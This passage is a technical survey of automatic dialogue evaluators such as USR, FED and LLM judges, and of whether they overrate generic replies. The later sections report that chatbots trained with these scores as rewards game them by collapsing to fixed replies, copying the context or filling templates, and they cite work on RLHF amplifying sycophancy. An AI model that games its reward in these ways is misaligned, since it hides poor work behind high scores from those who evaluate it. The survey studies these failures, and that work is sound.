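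This is fair evidence that USR fails to penalize dull replies on PersonaChat, but not that it scores them higher than interesting ones. If it did, its scores should have a clearly negative correlation with interest. Even the likelihood score's −0.10 could be due to chance, since a correlation on 240 replies has to reach about 0.13 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. It could also come from the penalty on long replies, which may be more interesting on average. Scoring a fixed "I don't know" reply would be a more direct test, but Mehri and Eskenazi didn't run one.

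### How FED uses follow-up remarks

FED rests on the idea that a user's next remark often reveals what they thought of the last reply. Someone who answers "That's not very interesting" has in effect rated it. FED has DialoGPT play the user and measures how likely it would be to make certain remarks. For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive follow-ups p₁, p₂, … and between one and four negative follow-ups n₁, n₂, …. The score is

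score = Σ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σ D(c + r, nᵢ)

where c + r is the context followed by the reply, and D is the log-likelihood that DialoGPT continues with that follow-up. Suppose there is one follow-up of each kind. If "That is really interesting!" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after a reply and "That's really boring" has a probability of 1 in 4,000, the score is −6.9 + 8.3, or 1.4.

FED scores eight qualities of single replies and ten of whole conversations, and an overall score averages the qualities at each level. De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, list all 63 follow-ups. Those for the two qualities closest to genericness are:

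| Quality | Positive follow-ups | Negative follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "I see, that's interesting."; "That's good to know. Cool!"; "That's a good point." | "That's a very generic response."; "Not really relevant here."; "That's not really relevant here." |
| Interesting | "Wow that is really interesting."; "That's really interesting!"; "Cool! That sounds super interesting." | "That's not very interesting."; "That's really boring."; "That was a really boring response." |

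Only one of the three complaints under "specific" is that the reply is generic. The other two are about relevance, and they are unlikely to follow a generic reply because it is relevant after almost anything. They fit a specific reply that belongs in a different conversation much better.

FED also doesn't measure whether a single reply is specific to its conversation, only whether it sounds specific when read alone. Mehri and Eskenazi gave DialoGPT the whole conversation only when scoring whether a reply was relevant or correct. For the other six qualities, including "specific", they gave it just the reply. For example, "They were!" would look vague without the question about the oysters.

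### How well FED tracks each quality

Mehri and Eskenazi tested FED on 124 conversations: 40 between a person and the chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the system. Five crowdworkers rated three replies from each conversation and then the conversation as a whole. For each reply, they answered no, somewhat or yes to questions about each quality and gave an overall rating from 1 to 5. The question about whether the reply was understandable allowed only no or yes.

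There are four versions of FED, because Mehri and Eskenazi used the two larger of DialoGPT's three sizes, with 345 million and 762 million parameters, and DialoGPT's developers had trained each of these both from scratch and starting from an earlier language model, GPT-2. Mehri and Eskenazi adjusted the follow-ups using the larger model that started from GPT-2. The Spearman correlations for single replies were:

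| Quality | Version used to adjust the follow-ups | Range over all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Engaging | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Specific | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Fluent | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Relevant | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Correct | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Understandable | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
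| Overall | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

For whole conversations, the same version of FED had an overall correlation of 0.44. Its correlations for individual qualities were 0.48 for depth of topic, 0.42 for diversity, 0.31 for understanding the user, 0.29 each for flexibility and being informative, 0.26 for being likeable, 0.25 for coherence, 0.17 for recovering from errors, 0.16 for being inquisitive and 0.12 for consistency.

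FED does best on the qualities that generic replies lack. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to DialoGPT's training on Reddit, where comments vary a lot in how interesting they are but are nearly always understandable. They also point out that people seldom remark on a reply's consistency, so DialoGPT has had little chance to learn when such remarks are likely.

These correlations are evidence against a preference for generic replies, at least in the scores for "interesting" and "specific". The evidence is limited because the test probably contained few generic replies. The average specificity rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, was 2.48 for Mitsuku, 2.56 for the human replies and 2.74 for Meena.

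### Do stock follow-ups respond to the reply?

FED's follow-ups are themselves generic remarks, and this could narrow its scores. The log-likelihood of a follow-up f splits in the same way as that of a reply:

D(c + r, f) = log p(f) + pointwise mutual information between f and c + r

The term log p(f) is the same for every reply, so it can't help FED rank them. Only the mutual information varies, and it should usually be close to zero for a remark that people could make after almost anything. Suppose "That's really interesting!" has a probability of 1 in 500 after a fascinating reply and 1 in 1,500 after a dull one. The logarithms are −6.2 and −7.3, a difference of only 1.1. The probability of a specific follow-up, such as a question about who directed the Turing film, could easily differ by a factor of thousands between replies.

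This narrowing is an inference, since neither Mehri and Eskenazi nor De Bruyn and colleagues report how much the likelihoods vary from reply to reply. Converting FED's overall score to the raters' scale by least squares would give it about a fifth of the spread of the raters' scores, but the same would be true of any score with a correlation of only 0.21.

The closest measurement comes from De Bruyn and colleagues, who tested each follow-up separately on FED's data. They used Blender, another chatbot, because its likelihoods tracked the ratings better than DialoGPT's. The likelihood of "Not really relevant here." had a correlation of 0.48 with the overall rating of a reply, and that of "That's a very generic response." had a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.16 for "That's really interesting!" and only 0.04 for "Wow! That's really cool!" The likelihood of these complaints therefore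 varies with the quality of the reply, while that of some of the praise hardly does. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected praise to be less informative, since people rarely congratulate someone on being relevant.

The direction of these correlations is more surprising. De Bruyn and colleagues explain that a positive correlation means a likelier follow-up goes with a lower rating. (They write of a low log-likelihood, but presumably mean a low negative log-likelihood.) For single replies, the correlation is positive for every follow-up, including all the praise. Blender thus gave "That's really interesting!" a slightly higher likelihood after replies that people liked less, yet FED raises a reply's score when that remark is likelier.

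One possible reason is that a good reply gives the user something definite to respond to, which makes any stock remark less likely. A reply with little content would then make both praise and complaints more likely. If so, the total probability of stock remarks could help detect generic replies, but FED largely cancels it out by subtracting one group of follow-ups from the other. When a quality has equal numbers of positive and negative follow-ups, as "specific" and "interesting" do, the subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common.

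De Bruyn and colleagues instead add up the likelihoods of five follow-ups, all chosen because they tracked the ratings well. Among them are "You're really boring." and "Not really relevant here." The sum has a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings of single replies, although this is probably too high because they chose the follow-ups on the same data. Separately, the five average 0.45. If each has a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings and ρ with each of the others, their sum should have a correlation of

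0.45 × √(5 / (1 + 4ρ))

which equals 0.51 when ρ is about 0.7. A reply that makes "You're really boring." likely therefore tends to make "Not really relevant here." likely too. The follow-ups seem to register that something is wrong with a reply without saying much about whether it is dull or off topic. De Bruyn and colleagues noticed something similar in early experiments, where follow-ups meant for one quality often tracked an unrelated one better.

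### A possible penalty on common replies

De Bruyn and colleagues also claim that FED doesn't calculate quite what its formula describes. According to them, it uses the log-likelihood of the conversation, the reply and the follow-up together, instead of the follow-up alone. Each D then gains an extra term, log p(c + r). With P positive and N negative follow-ups, the whole score gains

(P − N) × log p(c + r)

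For "specific" and "interesting", P and N are both 3, so the extra terms cancel. But for "relevant", De Bruyn and colleagues list three negative follow-ups and no positive ones, so the extra term is −3 log p(c + r). This term rewards improbable replies, whereas USR's likelihood score rewards probable ones. In the movie-suggestion example, the film question would gain 3 × 7.6, or about 23 points, over "I don't know" because it is less probable. A string of nonsense would gain even more.

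De Bruyn and colleagues observe that FED favors longer conversations. A negative multiple of the log-likelihood would have this effect, because longer texts are less probable. If De Bruyn and colleagues are right about the calculation, FED's overall score may penalize generic replies for a reason unrelated to the follow-ups.

### Could a fixed reply do well on FED?

No published study seems to show that FED prefers generic replies, and its scores correlate positively with interest, which suggests the opposite. But that correlation may not hold on other data. When Yeh and colleagues ran FED on the Topical-Chat replies from the USR study, its Spearman correlation with overall quality was −0.14, so it tended to score worse replies higher, though these were not necessarily the generic ones.

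Mehri and Eskenazi warn that a system could earn high scores by giving replies that tend to draw the right follow-ups. This should be easy for the six qualities that FED scores without the context, because a fixed reply gets the same score on each of them in every conversation. Exciting news, such as having just met an astronaut, would probably score better than "I don't know", even in answer to an unrelated question, because "I don't know" gives a user no reason to say "Wow that is really interesting."

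## Comparisons of many evaluators on the same replies

Yeh and colleagues compared 23 evaluators, including ADEM, RUBER, USR and FED, on the same ten sets of human ratings, but they didn't look at generic replies separately. Studies that replace good replies with dull ones and check whether the score falls give better evidence on generic replies.

### How the rankings change with the dataset

Yeh and colleagues used the developers' trained models where possible. They trained RUBER and BERT-RUBER themselves, on DailyDialog, because neither had a public version. The table gives Spearman correlations with the overall ratings of single replies. For comparison, it includes METEOR, a word-overlap score that also matches word stems and synonyms.

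| Evaluator | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic-Dialogues | Twitter (DSTC6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| RUBER | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| MAUDE | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
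| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

ADEM's only significant correlation is on Twitter replies, the kind it was trained on, and it is far below the 0.43 its developers reported. MAUDE does well only on PersonaChat, its training data, and on ConvAI2, which is based on PersonaChat. Yeh and colleagues conclude that most evaluators do best on the data their developers first tested them on. For single replies, they choose USR and DEB overall, along with two evaluators not in the table, GRADE, which represents the topics of a conversation as a graph, and USL-H, which, like USR, combines a likelihood score with classifiers.

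METEOR beats all seven learned evaluators on the Twitter data and all but USR on Topical-Chat. Yeh and colleagues think this is because fairly simple dialogue systems generated those replies. Many of the bad replies consist of irrelevant words, which a word-overlap score can detect.

An evaluator's correlation can differ widely between sets of replies, even when the conversations come from the same source. USR's correlation is 0.06 on the DailyDialog replies in the table, but 0.64 and 0.65 on two other sets of replies to DailyDialog conversations. FED's is 0.06 on the first set and 0.16 and 0.51 on the other two. The replies in the first set came from a generator and a retrieval system that both used the Transformer, a newer type of network. The replies in the other two sets came from an older type of generator. One of those sets also included human replies, and the raters for the other judged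 only whether a reply was coherent. A correlation therefore depends on the replies and the rating question as well as on the evaluator.

FED does poorly even on the single replies its developers collected. Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 there, compared with the published 0.21, perhaps because they ran one of FED's weaker versions. FED does better on whole conversations, at 0.32 on the same data, and is among the evaluators they recommend for scoring conversations.

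The comparison most relevant to generic replies is between generated and retrieved replies. USR's correlation is 0.15 for generated replies and 0.42 for retrieved ones, a wider gap than for any other evaluator in the table. Generic replies usually come from generators, and USR's likelihood score is higher for common sentences, which could explain the gap. But Yeh and colleagues suggest that generated replies may be harder to judge because they are longer and more complex. The two explanations can't be separated using their data, because nobody labeled which replies were generic.

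They also grouped the test items by context length. Most evaluators got worse as the context grew, while FED got better and DEB stayed about the same. They didn't group the items by reply length, so the comparison can't show whether other evaluators also tend to give short replies higher scores, as ADEM does.

Averaging the scores of all the evaluators gave a correlation of 0.47 on Topical-Chat, higher than USR's 0.42. Averaging cancels errors that differ between evaluators, but it can't remove a bias they share. Some of them probably share biases, because BERT-RUBER, GRADE and USL-H were all trained on DailyDialog and their scores are strongly correlated with one another.

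### What a correlation can hide

How much a bias towards generic replies changes an evaluator's correlation with human ratings depends on how many such replies the test set holds and on whether the raters like them. Suppose an evaluator has a correlation of r and treats generic replies like any others. Now add a bonus of b to the score of every generic reply, measured in standard deviations of the evaluator's scores. If a share g of the test replies is generic, and raters score these replies δ standard deviations higher than the rest on average, the correlation becomes

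(r + b × g(1 − g) × δ) / √(1 + b² × g(1 − g))

The table shows the result for an evaluator that starts at 0.42, like USR on Topical-Chat, and gets a bonus of one standard deviation. This bias is large enough to lift an average reply above about 84% of the others.

| Share of generic replies | Raters score them half a standard deviation higher | Raters score them the same | Raters score them half a standard deviation lower |
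|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

When 5% of the test replies are generic, the bias changes the correlation by at most 0.03. That is too small to notice, since a correlation of 0.42 measured on 300 replies has a standard error of about 0.05. The bias becomes obvious only if the test set has many generic replies and the raters dislike them. If the raters like them, as they may when asked only whether a reply is appropriate, the biased evaluator has a higher correlation than the unbiased one.

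Yeh and colleagues don't report how many replies in their datasets are generic, or how raters scored them, so an evaluator near the top of their ranking could still overrate generic replies. USL-H, one of the leading evaluators, tracked the ratings for "specific" in the FED data better than any other evaluator. That is slight evidence against the bias, because USL-H does respond to specificity.

### Replacing good replies with dull ones

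Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, altered real replies in 12 ways and checked whether evaluators' scores changed as they should. Their opening example is a conversation about an evening out that ends with "When shall we go?" DialogRPT, an evaluator trained largely on Reddit votes and replies, gave the real answer, "What about six?", a score of 0.05 and "OK. Let's make it." a score of 0.43. Khalid and Lee present the second reply as irrelevant because it doesn't answer the question, but it is also nearly generic, since it would suit many other proposals.

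For each kind of alteration, they took 100 conversations from each dataset and counted how often an evaluator failed to react correctly. The correct reaction is usually a clearly lower score for the altered reply. The table gives the error rates on DailyDialog for DialogRPT and a coherence score that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020. The coherence score uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how likely the reply is given the context, much like the likelihood part of USR.

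| Alteration | DialogRPT | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Random reply, or a later turn of the same conversation | 30% | 46% |
| Wrong pronouns | 48% | 8% |
| Wrong names | 60% | 49% |
| References reworded without changing the meaning (score should stay the same) | 56% | 3% |
| Other speaker's answer repeated before the reply | 98% | 1% |
| Contradiction of the context | 78% | 26% |
| Repeated words or phrases | 86% | 2% |
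| Words swapped for synonyms found in the context | 14% | 0% |
| Unnatural paraphrase | 42% | 0% |
| Natural paraphrase (score should stay the same) | 44% | 87% |
| Words shared by both speakers swapped for synonyms | 62% | 46% |
| Dull reply | 48% | 78% |

The coherence score misses dullness more often than any other alteration meant to make a reply worse. Its error rate for dull replies is even higher on the other two datasets, at 90% on Reddit and 86% on PersonaChat, compared with 53% and 47% for DialogRPT. Both evaluators penalize random replies more reliably than dull ones on all three datasets.

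These error rates include cases where the two scores were nearly equal, so a high rate may mean only that the evaluator did not score the dull reply clearly lower. Khalid and Lee counted a difference only if it was larger than the smallest shift in the mean score that would be significant in a t-test. With 100 conversations, that is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal, an evaluator that scores both kinds of reply the same on average would fail about 55 to 60% of the time. DialogRPT does only slightly better than that, so it hardly distinguishes dull replies from real ones. The coherence score does much worse, which suggests that it tends to score dull replies higher.

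However, not all of these dull replies are generic. Khalid and Lee made them by substituting a stock reply, giving a generic answer to a question, or repeating an earlier turn of the conversation. A repeated turn is specific to its conversation, and language models tend to give high probability to text that already appears in their input. The coherence score's apparent preference could therefore come largely from the repeats. Khalid and Lee don't report separate error rates for the three types, or human ratings of the altered replies. They did inspect 250 altered replies across all categories and found that 84% had the intended fault.

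Another of Pang and colleagues' scores, built only to detect logical contradictions, missed between 67% and 81% of the dull replies. This is less surprising, because a reply such as "I don't have a good answer to that" contradicts almost nothing.

Khalid and Lee also tested three models that predict user satisfaction in task-oriented dialogue, and these show the most extreme score compression. One of them gave nearly every conversation the same score, altered or not, which Khalid and Lee attribute to the very uneven distribution of ratings in its training data. This model failed on 98% of the dull replies. It failed on only 1% of the reworded references and 4% of the natural paraphrases, but those two alterations should leave the score unchanged, so an evaluator that always gives the same score would pass every test of that kind.

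Khalid and Lee didn't test ADEM, RUBER, USR or FED. They suspect that ADEM, RUBER and USR have similar problems, but the evidence for USR is only indirect, since it comes from the similarity between USR's likelihood score and the coherence score.

### Language models as raters

By 2023, researchers had begun asking general-purpose language models to rate dialogue. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues tested 30 of them in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models as Automatic Dialogue Evaluators* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 for ratings from 1 to 5 and averaged five attempts. For the open-source models, they asked a yes-or-no question about each quality and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

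They then ran seven of the stronger models on altered replies, including 2,811 dull ones based on DailyDialog and PersonaChat. A model passed if its score fell by more than 0.2 for a dull reply, or by more than 0.3 for a random one. The table also gives the Pearson correlation between each model's scores and ratings of how specific ordinary replies are.

| Model | Correlation for specificity | Marked down a random reply (relevance) | Marked down a dull reply (interest) | Marked down a dull reply (specificity) |
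|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.56 | 62.3% | 43.3% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.58 | 39.1% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Tulu-13B | 0.43 | 41.9% | 26.0% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 0.35 | 42.9% | 24.5% | 16.6% |
| Chimera-13B | 0.45 | 30.7% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.42 | 12.5% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Baize-13B | 0.35 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model marked down even half of the dull replies. ChatGPT had the highest correlation for specificity of all 30 models but lowered its specificity score for only about a quarter of the dull replies, so a high correlation can hide this weakness.

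A fixed threshold can't distinguish a model that fails to notice a dull reply from one that notices but scores all replies within a narrow range. Baize's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the specificity ratings, so it could tell specific replies from vague ones to some extent. But its score never fell by more than 0.2 in 2,811 attempts. The most likely explanation is that its scores for interest and specificity were close together. Comparing how often each model scored the dull reply below the original, by any margin, would avoid this problem.

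The specificity correlations are also less reliable than they look, because only one of the six datasets, the FED data, had human ratings for specificity. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the rest. On the human ratings alone, ChatGPT's correlation falls to 0.41, and GPT-4's is 0.34. They also used the FED data to rank all the models by how well they agreed with GPT-4's ratings, and again by how well they agreed with human ratings. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.87 for every other quality of single replies, but only 0.55 for specificity. GPT-4 therefore seems least reliable as a substitute for human raters on specificity, the quality that matters most here.

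### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in that study are now several generations old. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent comparison from DSTC12, the twelfth in a series of shared tasks on dialogue systems. Teams had to rate whole conversations on ten qualities using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The test set had 120 conversations between students and six chatbots from late 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the students rated their own conversations.

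The organizers' baseline, a prompt asking Llama-3-8B for scores from 1 to 5, beat both competing teams. Its average Spearman correlation over the ten qualities was 0.17, and theirs were 0.15 and 0.14. Even these low figures overstate performance, because the organizers ignored minus signs when averaging, in case a team had reversed a scale. With the signs included, the averages are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09. Correlations with the overall rating were higher, between 0.31 and 0.38.

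The ten qualities don't include specificity. The closest are curiosity (how much the chatbot tried to get to know the student) and proactivity (how well it moved the conversation along). For proactivity, the correlations were −0.02, −0.15 and 0.02, so these raters couldn't tell a chatbot that contributed something from one that only responded. This gives reason to doubt that they would penalize bland replies, though it doesn't test that directly. All the automatic raters also ranked the chatbot Mistral much higher than the students did. Mendonça and colleagues call this strange but don't explain it.

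Larger models do better on some faults. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, had language models play the users in conversations with eight open chatbots, and chose 600 of the results in six languages for human annotation. They then asked models including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to find the same faults as the annotators. The models came close to human performance on repetition and false statements. On lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the best had F1 scores below 0.4. (F1 combines the share of real faults that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

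MEDAL has eight labels for faults, none of them for dullness. A reply that is clear, relevant and true but adds nothing would count as faultless unless it repeated something, so a model could match the annotators on every label and still overrate generic replies. The annotators' overall ratings may reflect dullness, but the earlier objection also applies to a correlation with those ratings.

Bunched scores are still a concern when language models are the evaluators. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) note that one model may use all five points of a scale while another effectively uses three. They propose a statistical model that estimates each item's underlying quality from its scores. They measure a rater's breadth by taking the median estimated quality of the items it scored highest, subtracting the median for the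 items it scored lowest, and dividing the result by the same difference for human raters.

This ratio doesn't measure compression in the sense used here. It uses the highest and lowest scores a rater gave, so a rater that gives only 3s and 4s could still have a ratio near 1. Comparing the standard deviations of the model's and the humans' scores would be a more direct check.

Some researchers now try to prevent both problems through the prompt. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to give whole-number scores from 0 to 10, use the full range, and give lower scores for filler, such as long preambles and generic disclaimers. This shows what the researchers were worried about, but not whether the instructions work. It also suggests that the typical uninformative reply has changed. With current chatbots, it may be a long, polite paragraph instead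 of "I don't know".

### Are the older evaluators still in use?

These recent studies still use data collected for the older evaluators, but not the evaluators themselves. Neither the DSTC12 baseline nor the competing systems used ADEM, RUBER, USR or FED, but one team trained some of its systems partly on the human ratings from the FED paper. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations* (2025) uses the same ratings. Choi and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Topical-Chat replies from the USR paper.

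Reusing this data makes new raters easier to compare with old ones, but it tests them on replies from chatbots of 2020 or earlier. Mendonça and colleagues object in the MEDAL paper that most test sets in use predate chatbots based on large language models. A rater that correctly penalizes a short, dull reply from that period may still give a high score to a longer reply with just as little content.

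## What happens when an evaluator is used as a reward

An evaluator that overrates some replies can do far more harm when researchers use it to train a dialogue model than when they only use it to score finished ones. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, learns by trial and error to give replies that earn a high score, called the reward. If the evaluator overrates some kind of reply, the policy will tend to produce more of it.

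### The training loop

Each round of training has three steps. The policy reads a context and generates a reply, the evaluator scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The fullest test of dialogue evaluators in this role is the 2022 experiment by Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. They used a method called actor-critic, in which a second network (the critic) learns what score to expect. The policy's weights change in proportion to

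A(c, r) × ∇ log π(r | c)

where π(r | c) is the probability that the policy gives reply r after context c, and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest. The advantage A is roughly the amount by which the reply beat the critic's expectation. If the critic expects 3.0 and "I don't know" scores 3.3, the policy becomes a little more likely to say "I don't know". If a specific reply scores 2.9, the policy becomes less likely to give it. No person rates any replies during this process, so nothing corrects the evaluator's mistakes.

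### Why a small flaw can decide the outcome

A correlation is computed over all the replies in a test set, whereas training favors the ones with the highest scores. An evaluator can wrongly rank one generic reply first out of 100 and still have a nearly perfect correlation, but a system that always picks the top-scoring reply will pick the generic one.

Training also feeds on its own results. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on a model of people's preferences. It calculates how much a behavior spreads when training shifts a model towards higher rewards. For a small shift, the change in the behavior's frequency is proportional to its covariance with the reward. If a type of reply makes up a share g of the policy's output and scores d points more than the rest on average, this covariance is

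g × (1 − g) × d

With a lead of half a point, the covariance is 0.005 when the reply makes up 1% of the output and 0.125 when it makes up 50%. The same small training step therefore adds 25 times as many percentage points to the reply's share at 50% as at 1%. An overrated reply can be too rare to affect a correlation at the start of training and still come to dominate the output later.

### An early failure

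Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, had already encountered this problem with their own evaluator, AutoJudge, which uses ADEM's formula without the reference term. They had five dialogue systems each talk to a copy of itself, and trained AutoJudge on crowdworkers' ratings of the resulting 5,000 replies.

By the usual standards, AutoJudge worked. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.57, and 0.54 for systems whose replies it hadn't trained on. When Deriu and Cieliebak used it to pick the best of the five systems' replies at each turn, people rated the conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system.

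AutoJudge failed as a reward. Over 80 episodes of training, the policy's total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but its conversations were often incoherent or useless. Deriu and Cieliebak write that AutoJudge tended to give high scores to empty replies, repeated replies and a "single universal response". They think this happened because AutoJudge's training data contained no such replies.

This would explain why AutoJudge could choose replies but not train a policy. The five systems had learned from human conversations, so AutoJudge only had to choose among more or less ordinary replies. A policy in training can produce any reply, including ones unlike those used to measure the correlation. Adding artificial bad examples to AutoJudge's training data lowered its correlation to 0.50 and didn't improve the policy.

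### Six scores and one chatbot

In the 2022 experiment, Deriu and colleagues tested for this failure by using the chatbot Blenderbot as the policy and training it separately on six scores, none of which requires a reference reply. Three came from USR: its likelihood score (called the masked-language score in the paper), its retrieval score, and the combination of the two. The others were MAUDE, ATT (an adversarially trained "Turing test" for dialogue) and BlenderLM, which uses Blenderbot's own language model to score replies.

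They repeated this on three datasets: DailyDialog, PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences). Each run had 15 epochs of 500 updates. For each of the 18 pairings of score and dataset, they trained ten times and kept the run with the highest reward. The published results are therefore the most successful attempts to exploit each score, though the paper reports that almost all runs ended in one of three ways.

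In 13 of the 18 pairings, the kept run ended in what the paper calls a fixed reply. In three, the policy copied parts of the context, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two, it filled a template with words from the context, for example, replying that it wasn't sure it would like to do whatever the other person had just mentioned.

Many of the fixed replies are fluent. Blenderbot converged on "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" when it was trained on DailyDialog with MAUDE as the reward. In one example, it gave this reply to someone who had reported on a meeting at work, and MAUDE scored it 0.99 out of 1. When it was trained on Empathetic Dialogues with BlenderLM as the reward, it converged on "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?"

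Deriu and colleagues collected crowdworkers' ratings of 600 to 800 replies for each dataset. USR's retrieval score had Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 with these ratings, among the highest in this field. Even so, policies trained with this score as the reward learned to repeat one reply on PersonaChat and to copy the context on the other two datasets.

### Measuring collapse

Collapse is the state in which a policy gives the same or nearly the same reply to every context. Deriu and colleagues looked for it, and for the two related strategies, with four measures:

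- Response frequency is the share of test contexts that get the same reply.
- Lexical variety is the number of different tokens in all the replies, divided by the total number of tokens.
- BLEU is the usual word-overlap score, but with the context in place of the reference reply.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of different tokens that a reply and its context share, divided by the number of different tokens in the two together.

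They then applied these rules:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Response frequency above 0.7 |
| Copying | BLEU above 0.2 |
| Template | Response frequency below 0.1, lexical variety below 0.15 and Jaccard overlap above 0.05 |

The rules classified 13 of the 18 pairings. Deriu and colleagues judged the other five by hand and called them all fixed replies. That label is generous, since the most common reply made up 55%, 47%, 32%, 14% and 1% of the output. The case with 1%, BlenderLM on PersonaChat, even seems to meet all three conditions for a template. The paper states that the policy always returns its fixed reply, but this is roughly true of only eight pairings, in which the most common reply made up between 70% and 100% of the output.

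These measures detect repetition, so they can miss bland replies that vary in wording. If a policy rotated through 20 ways of saying "I'm not sure", each reply would have a response frequency of about 5% and share few words with the context, so it would match none of the rules.

In one run, the policy also became far more certain of its words. Its language-model loss fell from about 4 to about 0.5, while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and the response frequency from 0 to 0.94. If this loss is the usual average of −log p per token, the typical probability of a chosen token rose from about 2% to about 61%. A policy this certain rarely produces new replies, so it may never produce one that would score higher.

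The reply a policy learns therefore does not always get the highest possible score. On DailyDialog, the fixed reply that Blenderbot learned from USR's likelihood score scored 0.505, but copying the context would have scored 0.811. Collapse to a bad reply is evidence that the evaluator scores that reply too highly, but the evaluator may have even worse weaknesses that training did not expose.

### Do the learned strategies beat human replies?

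Deriu and colleagues compared the learned strategies' scores with those of the human replies in each dataset. In the table, "Policy" is the fixed reply, copying strategy or template that the policy learned.

| Score | PersonaChat, humans | PersonaChat, policy | DailyDialog, humans | DailyDialog, policy | Empathetic Dialogues, humans | Empathetic Dialogues, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, likelihood | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.384 | 0.912 |
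| USR, retrieval | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.994 |
| USR, combined | 7.512 | 7.542 | 7.904 | 7.091 | 7.611 | 7.240 |
| MAUDE | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| ATT | 0.0024 | 0.813 | 0.0006 | 0.435 | 0.120 | 0.731 |
| BlenderLM | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.333 |

The learned strategy scores higher than the human replies in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but the human scores on two of the datasets are doubtful. Deriu and colleagues also scored a BERT ranker, a system that selects an existing reply. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, its scores are identical to those of the human replies on every metric except BlenderLM. Crowdworkers gave the two sets of replies different average ratings, so the replies can't all have been the same. Someone probably copied a row by mistake, and it's impossible to tell from the paper which row is wrong. The doubt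 affects ten of the 18 comparisons, none of them on PersonaChat.

On PersonaChat, USR's likelihood score for the fixed reply was more than three times the average for human replies. The gap was much smaller for the retrieval score (0.977 against 0.927), partly because human replies already scored close to the maximum of 1. MAUDE scored the fixed reply slightly below the human ones. However, the policy gave this exact reply only 70% of the time, and its full output averaged 0.98 in a separate table.

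ATT was already failing as an evaluator on PersonaChat. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.10, and it gave human replies a score of only 0.0024, though it was meant to recognize them. That low score helps explain why ATT's results look the most dramatic, with its fixed reply scoring over 300 times as high as the human replies.

USR's combined score is less resistant to such patterns than Deriu and colleagues suggest. They reconstructed the two templates by hand, and the score rated both below the human replies. But the policy's own output on Empathetic Dialogues averaged 8.67, well above both the reconstructed template (7.24) and the human replies (7.61). The combined score also does not resist plain copying at all. Repeating the context word for word earned 9.43 on DailyDialog, 9.62 on Empathetic Dialogues and 8.93 on PersonaChat, more than the human replies in each case.

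On PersonaChat, the copying strategy learned from the combined score got 7.542 and humans got 7.512. The paper calls this difference of 0.03 "a significant margin", but plain copying, which led by about 1.4, is much better evidence of the weakness.

### Fixed replies are not always generic

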